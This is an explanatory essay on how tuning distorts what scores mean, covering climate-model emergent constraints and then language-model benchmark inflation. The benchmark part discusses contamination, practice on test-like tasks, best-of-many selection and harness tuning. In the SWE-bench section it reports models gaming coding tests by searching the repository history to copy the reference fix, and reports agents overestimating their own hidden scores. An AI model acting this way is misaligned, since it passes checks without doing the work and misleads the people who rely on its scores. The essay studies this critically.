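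A stricter standard would leave fewer versions, but no version can match everything. Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2024), in *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, split a model's average squared error into two parts:

total error = error that depends on the settings + error that no setting can remove

Because of the second part, developers have to choose where the model will be wrong. For example, an earlier study of another model found that the best settings for the Amazon rainforest were not the best for other regions. Two versions of a model can have the same total error but very different patterns of error around the world.

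Peatier and colleagues used an emulator to test 100,000 combinations of settings and kept those it predicted would outperform the released version. They sorted these by where their errors lay and picked a varied set to run in the actual model. They say such versions could warm quite differently, but they have not yet measured this. They found that the model's errors depend on relatively few independent combinations of its settings, which helps explain why developers who tune by hand often get close to the best possible score. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because developers can reach it without getting the details right.

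Settings matter this much in other models besides the French one. Duffy, Medeiros and colleagues, in *Perturbing Parameters to Understand Cloud Contributions to Climate Change*, varied 45 settings in CAM6, an American atmosphere model. Cloud feedback varied about as much across the 206 versions they analysed as it does across the CMIP6 ensemble.

### Today's particles and the particles before industry

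Aerosol forcing has a similar problem, made worse by a lack of pre-industrial measurements. The forcing depends on how much human activity has changed the particles in the air since then, but scientists can measure only today's particles.

Suppose that the amount of particles in the air equals daily emissions multiplied by the number of days they stay there. Two invented models both have natural emissions of 5 units a day:

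| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Human emissions (units per day) | 10 | 2.5 |
| Days in the air | 4 | 8 |
| Amount today | 60 | 60 |
| Amount before industry | 20 | 40 |
| Increase | 40 | 20 |

Both models match a measurement of 60 today, yet the increase since pre-industrial times is twice as large in one as in the other.

Lee, Reddington and Carslaw (2016), in *On the relationship between aerosol model uncertainty and radiative forcing uncertainty*, looked for this effect in a perturbed-parameter ensemble of a global aerosol model. They found that a tight match to observed particle concentrations narrowed the range of forcings only slightly. One reason is that today's concentrations aren't very sensitive to natural emissions, which determined pre-industrial concentrations. The main reason is that many versions of the model, which Lee and colleagues call "equifinal", match today's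 observations equally well but still produce a wide range of forcings.

They also warn that tuning a few processes until a model agrees with observations can give a misleading impression that the model is robust. If several groups did this, their models would agree closely about today's particles, and an outsider could easily mistake that agreement for knowledge of the forcing.

Gettelman's analysis of a CAM6 ensemble found that aerosol forcing and cloud feedback are related, and that both depend on the clouds a model version starts with. Rain formation in warm clouds and the behaviour of ice are especially important to this link. Developers who adjust those processes to correct today's clouds may therefore change both the past cooling and the future warming that the model simulates.

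### Right prediction, wrong reason

The experiments so far show that a good match to average clouds isn't enough. Scientists who propose emergent constraints usually choose something more specific and give a physical reason why it should predict warming. In a well-known example, *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing* (Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne, 2014), the predictor is how strongly a model mixes air between the lowest part of the atmosphere and the layers above.

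This mixing carries moisture up and out of the layer where low clouds form. As the climate warms, the mixing removes more moisture, and the increase is larger in models that already mix strongly. Those models should therefore lose more low cloud and warm more. Observations suggested fairly strong mixing, which favoured the models with higher sensitivity.

Wagman and Jackson (2018), in *A Test of Emergent Constraints on Cloud Feedback and Climate Sensitivity*, tested this constraint and an older one by Fasullo and Trenberth, which uses relative humidity in the tropics and subtropics. They used a calibrated ensemble of versions of CAM3.1, an earlier American atmosphere model. For each version, they calculated both predictors in the present climate and compared them with that version's climate sensitivity and individual feedbacks.

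Parts of both predictors correlated with sensitivity. Versions of the model in which the convection formulas produced more mixing were more sensitive, as were versions with more humid air in the tropical zone where winds converge. Mixing by the larger air movements that the model simulates directly also correlated with sensitivity, but only in versions where this mixing exceeded a certain strength.

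But neither convective mixing nor tropical humidity was linked to the kind of cloud response originally proposed for it. Each was correlated with a different geographical pattern of cloud feedback. When Wagman and Jackson used the mixing predictor and the humidity of the dry subtropical air to constrain climate sensitivity, the estimated range became narrower and higher. They warned that the narrowing could be spurious, because the physical mechanisms were poorly understood and the ensemble's subtropical humidity was biased.

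Someone who only wants a forecast might not mind if a correlation has an unexpected cause, but the cause matters more once developers adjust their models towards the predictor. If strong mixing removes low cloud, correcting the mixing should improve the feedback. If the mixing and the feedback both depend on a third setting, a group could correct the mixing in another way and leave the feedback unchanged.

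Zhao and colleagues also calculated Sherwood's measures for their three versions. The convective part should have been highest in the most sensitive version, but it was lowest there, at 0.44, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 in the others. The less sensitive versions carried more water out of the lowest layer as the climate warmed, but most of it reached only middle heights, where it sustained clouds that reflect sunlight. This outweighed any loss of cloud lower down.

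This counterexample doesn't refute the constraint, because three versions of one model can't show what explains the differences between dozens of others. Sherwood's own results also left considerable variation in sensitivity among models with the same mixing. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, consider the constraint one of the more compelling ones, partly because CMIP5 models use many different formulas for the lowest layer of the atmosphere. But they worry about other clouds, because in some single-model ensembles most of the variation in sensitivity comes from deep convection or middle-level clouds. If CMIP5 models happened to vary too little in those, a constraint on low clouds would explain most of the CMIP5 spread but leave out a large part of the real uncertainty.

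### Relationships that come from shared simplifications

Predictors are especially easy to find in an ensemble made from one model. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an observable quantity will be related to a feedback if both depend on the same model settings, whether or not the real climate works that way.

Relationships found within one model's ensemble often fail on other models. In 2005, Piani and colleagues used a very large ensemble of one model to find patterns in today's climate that predicted climate sensitivity. The patterns worked within that ensemble but gave inaccurate predictions for CMIP models. Jackson, Hattab and Huerta (2014), in *(non) Emergent Constraints*, found the same problem with CAM3.1. Their patterns predict the sensitivity of CAM3.1's versions very well but "fail spectacularly" on the CMIP models. They thought the main reason was that the processes behind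 CAM3.1's sensitivity left a mark on its present climate unlike that of any other model.

According to Sanderson and colleagues, Masson and Knutti tried in 2013 to constrain climate sensitivity with an idea similar to Cox's later use of natural temperature variations, and found no usable constraint. Some predictors were positively correlated with sensitivity in one kind of ensemble and negatively correlated in the other. A group that calibrated its model with such a predictor could move the model's sensitivity in the wrong direction.

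Using models from different groups reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the groups may all have made the same simplification. This may have happened with soil, since many climate models use similar formulas for how fast it releases carbon as it warms. In CMIP5, a simple function of soil temperature and plant growth could reproduce most of the models' soil carbon, but not the carbon measured in real soil. Sanderson and colleagues call such an ensemble a perturbed-parameter ensemble "in disguise", because its members differ mainly in the numbers used in the same formula.

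They illustrate the danger with two very simple climate models. The first treats the ocean as a single layer:

C × dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the warming, F is the forcing, C is the heat capacity of the layer, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. The second model adds a deep ocean, with its own warming T₀, that draws heat from the surface:

C × dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

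The product εγ controls how strongly the deep ocean slows surface warming. Sanderson and colleagues made 50 versions of each model. In both ensembles, the forcing rose by 0.05 watts per square metre a year for 140 years, roughly as it would if carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, and then stayed level for another 140, with some random variation throughout.

In both ensembles, warming by year 70 was a good predictor of warming by year 140. In the one-layer ensemble it also predicted warming by year 280, but in the two-layer ensemble it did so much less well, because two models can warm equally at first and still end up at different temperatures. While the deep ocean is still cold, the surface warming is roughly F ÷ (λ + εγ). With the year-70 forcing of 3.5 watts per square metre, a model with a λ of 0.8 and an εγ of 1.2 warms by about 1.75 °C, and so does a model with a λ of 1.4 and an εγ of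 0.6. Once the deep ocean has caught up, the warming is F ÷ λ. With the final forcing of 7 watts per square metre, the first model eventually warms by 8.75 °C and the second by 5 °C.

The relationship is strong in the one-layer models because they leave out the deep ocean. A scientist who had only these models might take its strength as evidence of good physics. Sanderson and colleagues had also adjusted the models' settings to make up for the missing layer, so the models matched the range of warming in the first 140 years, and that match would hide the flaw.

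For this reason, Sanderson and colleagues treat a strong emergent constraint partly as a warning that the models may be too alike. They would prefer to use it to decide which processes need better observations or more varied formulas, rather than to narrow a forecast directly. Their approach seems too cautious for the spring snow constraint, where the physics is simple, but reasonable for most constraints on climate sensitivity.

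### Where correcting the present should help

Some clouds behave more like the snow. In *Investigating physical constraints on climate feedbacks using a perturbed parameter ensemble*, Tsushima, Ringer and colleagues (2020) used a large ensemble of versions of the Met Office model to identify three tropical settings in which the same processes drive today's clouds and their feedbacks: deep convection over the ocean, deep convection over land, and stratocumulus over the ocean. In each setting, warming reduced the main types of cloud roughly in proportion to how much of them each version started with.

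For example, if each degree of warming removes 5% of the stratocumulus, a model with 40% cover loses 2 percentage points per degree and a model with 20% cover loses 1. If observations show 30% cover, modelers should tune both models to match, a θ adjustment that will bring their feedbacks closer together.

It works only if the groups correct the amount of cloud, because the sunlight that clouds reflect depends on both how much of the sky they cover and how bright they are. A group whose model has too little cloud could brighten the clouds until they reflected the right amount of sunlight. The planet's energy would then balance, but the model would still have too little cloud to lose as the climate warms.

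Modeling groups mostly tune the global energy balance, which leaves individual regions free to differ. This may be why some regional cloud measurements still help predict cloud feedback. *Relationship between tropical cloud feedback and climatological bias in clouds*, by Thackeray, Zelinka and colleagues, compares 55 models from CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Its predictor is how much clouds between 40 and 50 degrees south reduce the sunlight absorbed at the surface. Models in which these clouds block more sunlight tend to have a stronger tropical cloud feedback, with a correlation of at least 0.70 in magnitude in all three generations.

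The ten models whose clouds in this belt block the most sunlight have an average climate sensitivity of 4.35 °C, compared with 2.85 °C for the ten whose clouds block the least. Clouds there block an observed 73.5 watts per square metre, while the models average 76.1 ± 11.6. Using the relationship in CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, Thackeray and colleagues narrowed the estimate of tropical cloud feedback from 0.56 ± 0.51 to 0.52 ± 0.34 watts per square metre per degree.

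So today's clouds still carry some information about the future after decades of tuning. But a correlation of 0.70 leaves half of the variation in the feedback unexplained, so it is consistent with the existence of models like Zhao's three versions. Correcting a model's southern clouds also may not improve its tropical feedback, depending on which process the group changes.

### Has anyone used up the snow constraint?

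Williamson and colleagues imagine developers correcting one predictor after another until the models' forecasts converge. Spring snow should be the best test of this, because as early as 2006 Hall and Qu urged developers to correct it.

Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, checked how far this had gone. The snow relationship was as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier generations of models. A similar relationship for sea ice remained but was slightly weaker. The CMIP6 models disagreed about the seasonal feedbacks of snow and ice roughly as much as the CMIP5 models had.

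A few bad models partly explain the lack of progress. Many models had improved, more clearly for sea ice than for snow, but some outliers simulated snow cover, surface reflectivity or ice thickness so poorly that the overall spread hardly changed. Those outliers probably also help keep the correlation strong, since a relationship is easier to see when the predictor varies widely.

So the constraint was still usable after modeling groups had known about it for 16 years. CMIP6 couldn't show whether correcting the spring snow in every model would narrow the range of long-term feedbacks, because not all the groups had made that correction. Given the physics, I think it would, but we can't test this until the worst models improve.

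### Have constraints made the models converge?

Williamson and colleagues would welcome convergence among models if the constraints were accurate. But they worry that a new ensemble could keep the old one's errors while losing the spread that scientists need to test the constraint again. As of 2020, they had not yet seen constraints narrow an ensemble too far.

Williamson and colleagues describe a 2020 analysis by Schlund and colleagues, which found that several constraints derived from CMIP5 predicted climate sensitivity less well in CMIP6. Tuning towards these constraints probably wasn't the cause, because it should have brought the models' sensitivities closer together, and CMIP6 had a wider range than CMIP5. Many groups had introduced new cloud formulas, which can weaken an old relationship by adding differences between models that it doesn't cover. In particular, many models changed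 how they handle clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, and scientists think this explains some of the highest sensitivities.

Another example, from the cloud study by Thackeray and colleagues, is a predictor based on a constraint from 2018. It compares the effect of clouds over warm and cool parts of the ocean. Its correlation with tropical cloud feedback was −0.15 in CMIP3, 0.80 in CMIP5 and 0.23 in CMIP6. The relationship was missing from CMIP3 too, so CMIP5 was probably the exception, and the drop in CMIP6 need not mean that developers weakened the predictor by optimizing models for it.

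An older constraint based on the southern hemisphere's energy balance was strong in CMIP3 and negligible in CMIP5. A few CMIP3 models with unrealistically bright subtropical clouds had produced most of the relationship. The relationship may have weakened because later models corrected that error, which would be harmless, or it may have been a coincidence in a small ensemble.

Past warming is different because developers have already "used" it, as Sanderson and colleagues put it. But the models still disagree about the future. Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* that, after six phases of CMIP, models still differed substantially in climate sensitivity, cloud feedback and aerosol forcing.

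They suspect even this spread may be too small. One reason, Peatier and colleagues suggest, is that modeling groups rarely check whether another version of their own model would match today's climate just as well but warm by a different amount.

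## How does optimizing for a benchmark change what its score means?

A language model's benchmark score can rise because the model has become more capable, or because somebody has made it better at that benchmark in particular. Developers have several ways of doing the second, and some of them improve the underlying ability too:

| How the score rises | What happens to the underlying ability |
|---|---|
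| Contamination: the training data contain the benchmark's questions or answers | Little or no improvement |
| Test-task training: the model practises similar tasks | Improves at that type of task, which may be narrower than the ability people care about |
| The developer tests many versions and publishes the best score | Improves only as far as the versions really differ |
| The developer adjusts the prompts or supporting software | Improves for users who get the same prompts and software |
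| The model satisfies the grader without doing the task | No improvement |

If optimizing for a benchmark raises every developer's score by the same number of points, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right, as with the equal boosts in the invented ensemble. If some developers gain much more than others, the ranking also becomes less accurate and the scores correlate less with other abilities.

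### Practice with the type of question

Language models trained after November 2023 do much better on some benchmarks than older models trained with the same amount of computing. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested whether training on the tasks being tested could explain this.

They compared 56 base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but haven't had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. For each benchmark they fitted

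accuracy = accuracy from guessing + a × max(0, log(computing) − threshold) + lead of newer models

The middle term is zero until a model has used enough computing to beat guessing, then rises steadily. The last term applies only to models trained after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and answers into a model's early training. With equal computing, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

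Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the training, probably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

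As a check, the researchers deliberately created the same kind of lead by training copies of older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers then trained both groups on more practice material, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

The newer models might also have memorized the questions, so the researchers changed the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't list the possible answers. The model's answer is the one it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had almost no lead. When the researchers listed the answers as options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the options from MMLU cut the lead there from 7 points to 1. This suggests the newer models were better at multiple-choice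 tests without necessarily knowing more.

Whether this counts as inflation depends on the outcome being forecast. Skill at multiple choice is part of θ for someone forecasting the score on another multiple-choice exam, but part of φ for someone forecasting how much a model knows. GSM8K is harder to judge, because practising 600,000 mathematical problems could well teach a model some mathematics. The experiment shows that older models needed little extra computation to catch up, but it doesn't prove that the newer models' lead was false.

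Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly outscored the Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in its early training, while Pythia's training data probably contained very little. After the extra training, all three families improved with more computing power in nearly the same way, so the original ranking had mostly reflected how each developer prepared its models.

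Practising on 64,000 examples also reduced the amount of training older models needed to beat guessing on MMLU, from around 10²² arithmetic operations to about 6 × 10²⁰. A model that scores no better than guessing may therefore be more capable than its score indicates.

### Questions the model has seen before

The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the result for each model as

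inflation gap = score on public questions − score on matched new questions

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, and matched them to the originals by number of steps and size of answers. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Human solvers finished an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder.

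The worst-affected models lost about 8% on the new problems. Nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, but the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard lost a lot, so readers relying on their inflated scores would have overrated them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the text of the original problems. Models more likely to do so tended to have larger drops in score, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorization therefore probably explains some of the inflation, but much of it has other causes.

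Even the inflated scores were informative. Phi-2's score fell 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model over 25 times its size. Mistral Large showed no drop, although the smaller Mistral models did. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

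That is good evidence that inflation was small among the best models of 2024, but only on an easy test. The top models had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K, and a model that can solve nearly every problem has little to gain from memorizing the answers. Other tests left more room for inflation. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, researchers in 2024 wrote a matched version of a public question-answering benchmark and tested 20 models on both. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public one.

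Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of their training data by searching for matching text. But paraphrased questions can get past this search, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 the argument had moved from school mathematics to programming. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a real bug report from a public software project and must change the code to fix it. The project's own tests, which the model can't see, then check whether the change works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had checked, and developers soon quoted their models' scores on it in most major releases.

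OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests checked for details that were not in the bug report. One required a new function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

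These flaws increase the advantage a model can gain from contamination. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model using only the bug reports would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model that had memorized the original repairs could score higher, because the repairs contain the details missing from the bug reports.

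OpenAI found signs that this was happening. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option added in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that option, although the bug report did not. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, so 6.2 points is closer to an upper limit on this kind of gain than an estimate of it.

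OpenAI also had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer meant better real-world programming. That conclusion goes further than the audit's evidence, because the audit did not measure how many points each model had gained from memory. Contamination had affected models from all three developers, but these results don't show whether it had affected them equally.

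### A replacement that lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model could recite a complete repair. But the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

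It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Software engineers identified 249 faulty tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200. Some faults could lower scores because the tests again rejected correct work, while others could raise them because the tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had separately audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. If so, an honest solver could reach at most 76 to 85%, and the best models were already in that range.

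Developers knew that memorization might be raising their models' scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI acknowledged evidence of memorization in a note beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic reported that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged faulty, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without them and see whether the ranking changes.

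Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, did make that comparison, on a different benchmark, SWE-Milestone. In 25 of its 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or file location that the instructions didn't give and a model couldn't infer. Parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. These tests lowered scores considerably and favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names, but when Ding removed them, the overall ranking stayed the same.

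### Looking up the answer during the test

A model doesn't need to remember a repair if it can find one. Software projects keep a history of every change, and the SWE-Bench Pro test environment included the complete history, with the correct repair in it. Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers, found that two Claude models had sometimes used ordinary commands to find the repair and copy it. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), this happened in more than a tenth of the runs Datacurve reviewed for those models, while most other models didn't do it. (Datacurve later had to retract scores on its own benchmark after a similar leak, as Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports.)

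The coding-tool company Cursor found much more copying in a newer Claude model. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

The drop in the model's score once it could no longer look up the repairs is a better guide to the inflation than that 63%, because the model might have solved some of the same tasks without copying.

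*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that another model, GLM-5.2, lost 21 points under similar restrictions. It also notes that a programmer's unsolved bug has no repair to look up. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Since some models copied often and others rarely or never, this inflation can easily put them in the wrong order.

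A model can also pass the tests with work that isn't good enough to use. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which high-scoring models often wrote code changes that a project's maintainers would not have accepted. These models did part of the task, so their scores still mean something, but less than a reader might assume.

### Publishing the best of many versions

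A developer can raise its score without changing any model by testing several and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ranking's operators let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 during the three months that the researchers monitored, and they found no academic laboratories testing privately. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller company that competes on the same ranking.

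Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect its score. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. But a company that could hide the lower score would still benefit from reporting only the higher one.

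The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of two identical models would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. (Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differ in quality, but their summaries of the result conflict: one gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and the other about 50 from 20.)

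Real versions of a model differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is genuine. The genuine share is calculated the same way as the slope in the invented ensemble. If the versions' true quality had a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the noise in their scores, half of the winner's advantage would be real. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Voters' preferences probably explain at least part of that wider gap.

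*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on some cases, and the researchers then graded it on hidden ones. Each model tried every task eight times. For the seven strongest models, picking the attempt with the best hidden score added 14 to 18 points to the average. Picking by the score on the visible cases kept about half of that gain.

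Private testing on Chatbot Arena also gave companies more of its users' prompts, which they could use for test-task training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received less than a third between them. The researchers then trained a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. This shows how unequal access could affect the ranking, but not how much each company used the data.

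### Prompts and supporting software

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, often called a harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model tools, shows it the results and may let it try again. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, which makes it difficult to compare scores over time. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own test results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it warns that it upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026.

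Users benefit from such improvements if they get the same harness. But developers usually choose their own harness and prompt, and they can tailor either to a benchmark. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the scores that companies published with several major releases around the beginning of September. Taken at face value, the scores placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 at coding, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not believe that ranking, and found that the companies had disclosed too little about their prompts, tools and methods for a fair comparison.

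The effect extends beyond agents. Zhang and colleagues used one standard prompt for every model and warned that some of their scores could be lower than those the developers had reported. The choice of prompt changed the exact scores, but the same models still did worse on the new problems.

### Public and hidden questions in 2026

New benchmarks provide a baseline for how closely scores on two sets of questions agree before developers have had time to optimize for one of them. *GreekMMLU* (2026) divides its exam questions into a public and a private set. Models' scores on the two sets had a correlation above 0.98 in every subject area, and the rankings were nearly the same. However, a high correlation alone couldn't rule out score inflation that was the same for every model.

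Rankings in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that combines public and internal datasets, were less stable. Ranking models on question answering with the public data alone shifted them by an average of 4.2 places, and about 41% moved by at least five. The higher-ranked models moved more. Uneven optimization would produce this pattern, but the internal datasets also cover different material, and some models may be better at it.

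OWE-Bench applies the same scoring rule to visible and hidden cases. All 14 models scored lower on the hidden ones, by an average of 18 points. This gap arises while an agent adjusts its work to the cases it can see, so it has little to do with training data. The hidden cases sometimes cover different conditions, so they may also be harder.

Ten of the eleven models compared had a gap of between 10 and 22 points. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and grading on the visible cases would have moved it from eighth to fifth among all 14 models. When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to predict their scores on the hidden cases, they overestimated by an average of 21 points.

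## Do benchmark scores still forecast other abilities?

Benchmark scores are still a good guide to other abilities when comparing weak models with strong ones, but a poor guide to which of the best few models is better or whether a client would accept a model's work. Optimizing for benchmarks may be one reason. Forecasts can also fail because the best models have nearly reached a benchmark's maximum score, or because the real task needs an ability that the benchmark doesn't test.

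### From a table of scores to a forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto began with a table of scores that had a row for each of 77 base models, from 21 families, and a column for each of eight benchmarks. The benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, along with tests of common sense, truthfulness and understanding of several languages.

Ruan and colleagues then reduced the eight columns to three with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component was roughly an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%, so they treated them as measures of a model's abilities.

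Next they checked that these measures grow with computing power, as abilities should. Within each family, the first component followed a nearly straight line (R² above 0.9):

ability = a × log(computing) + b

Each family has its own a and b. The forecast doesn't need this step, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developer has not published how much computing it used.

The last step fits an S-shaped curve to the target task:

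score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = c + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three ability measures, and the fit determines c and the weights. (An extra constant, which was 1 in most experiments, allows for tasks on which even weak models score above zero.)

As an invented example, suppose a model's score depends on only one ability, S, and is the logistic function of z = 2S − 3. Models with S = 0 and S = 0.5 score only 5% and 12%, but those two scores are enough to determine the curve, which gives 73% at S = 2 and 95% at S = 3.

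### How well it forecast stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models that had used no more computing than the smallest Llama 2 model, then tested them on the 30 that had used more. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and two kinds of arithmetic. Earlier researchers had called these abilities "emergent" because scores seemed to jump from near zero as models grew. The curves forecast the jumps accurately, often when fitted to models that barely beat guessing. Forecasts based on computing alone had much larger errors.

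The method also forecast how well chatbots would do as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task, but there is less evidence for this. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, and only GPT-4 on the other. The forecasts, which relied heavily on programming scores, were close even though the held-out models scored over 10 points higher than the rest.

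In September 2024, Ruan and colleagues ran a stricter test of the fitted curves they had published that May, checking them against 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves still worked, but the test ended just as developers began to release models that reason at length before answering, so it doesn't show whether the curves also work for those models.

The method also doesn't account for contamination. In the invented example, if contamination adds 0.5 to the estimated S of a model whose true S is 1.5, the forecast rises from 50% to 73%. The same error at a true S of 3 raises it only from 95% to 98%. Using several benchmarks helps unless the developer has prepared for all of them. With eight benchmarks, a 20-point boost on one raises a plain average by only 2.5 points.

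*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on the target tasks can make performance appear more predictable, citing experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. If developers prepare models for both the predictor and the target, scores on both rise together. The forecast then succeeds, but its success doesn't show that it would work on a task nobody had prepared for.

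### Is the common ability just size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to treating principal components of benchmark scores as abilities, because the largest component mostly reflects model size. Kearns also objects that the technique counts all variation in scores as ability, including variation that comes from errors in the benchmarks.

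In Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", a model's size influences several underlying abilities, which in turn influence its scores. The rest of each score is treated as measurement error. To compare the two methods, Kearns used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 sets of reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Kearns hid one set at a time, estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden set, and forecast the top 20%.

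| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Both ability methods forecast better than size alone on all 19 sets, so the components contain information beyond size. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one set, which tests working out sequences of events. Kearns's method may be easier to interpret because its abilities correspond to recognizable groups of questions, but this test doesn't establish that it forecasts better.

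The errors are also fairly large. Kearns found that the component method's typical error on the median set was about 0.8 in log-odds. Before allowing for guessing, an error that size is enough to turn a true score of 50% into a forecast of about 70%. All 19 sets come from the same benchmark, so this is an easier test than forecasting a different kind of work.

Model size explains part of the correlation between benchmark scores. The average correlation between the 19 sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. The relationship is therefore likely to be weaker among models of similar size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another statistical model based on underlying abilities, which also allows for systematic differences between language model families.

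### Benchmarks still agree with one another

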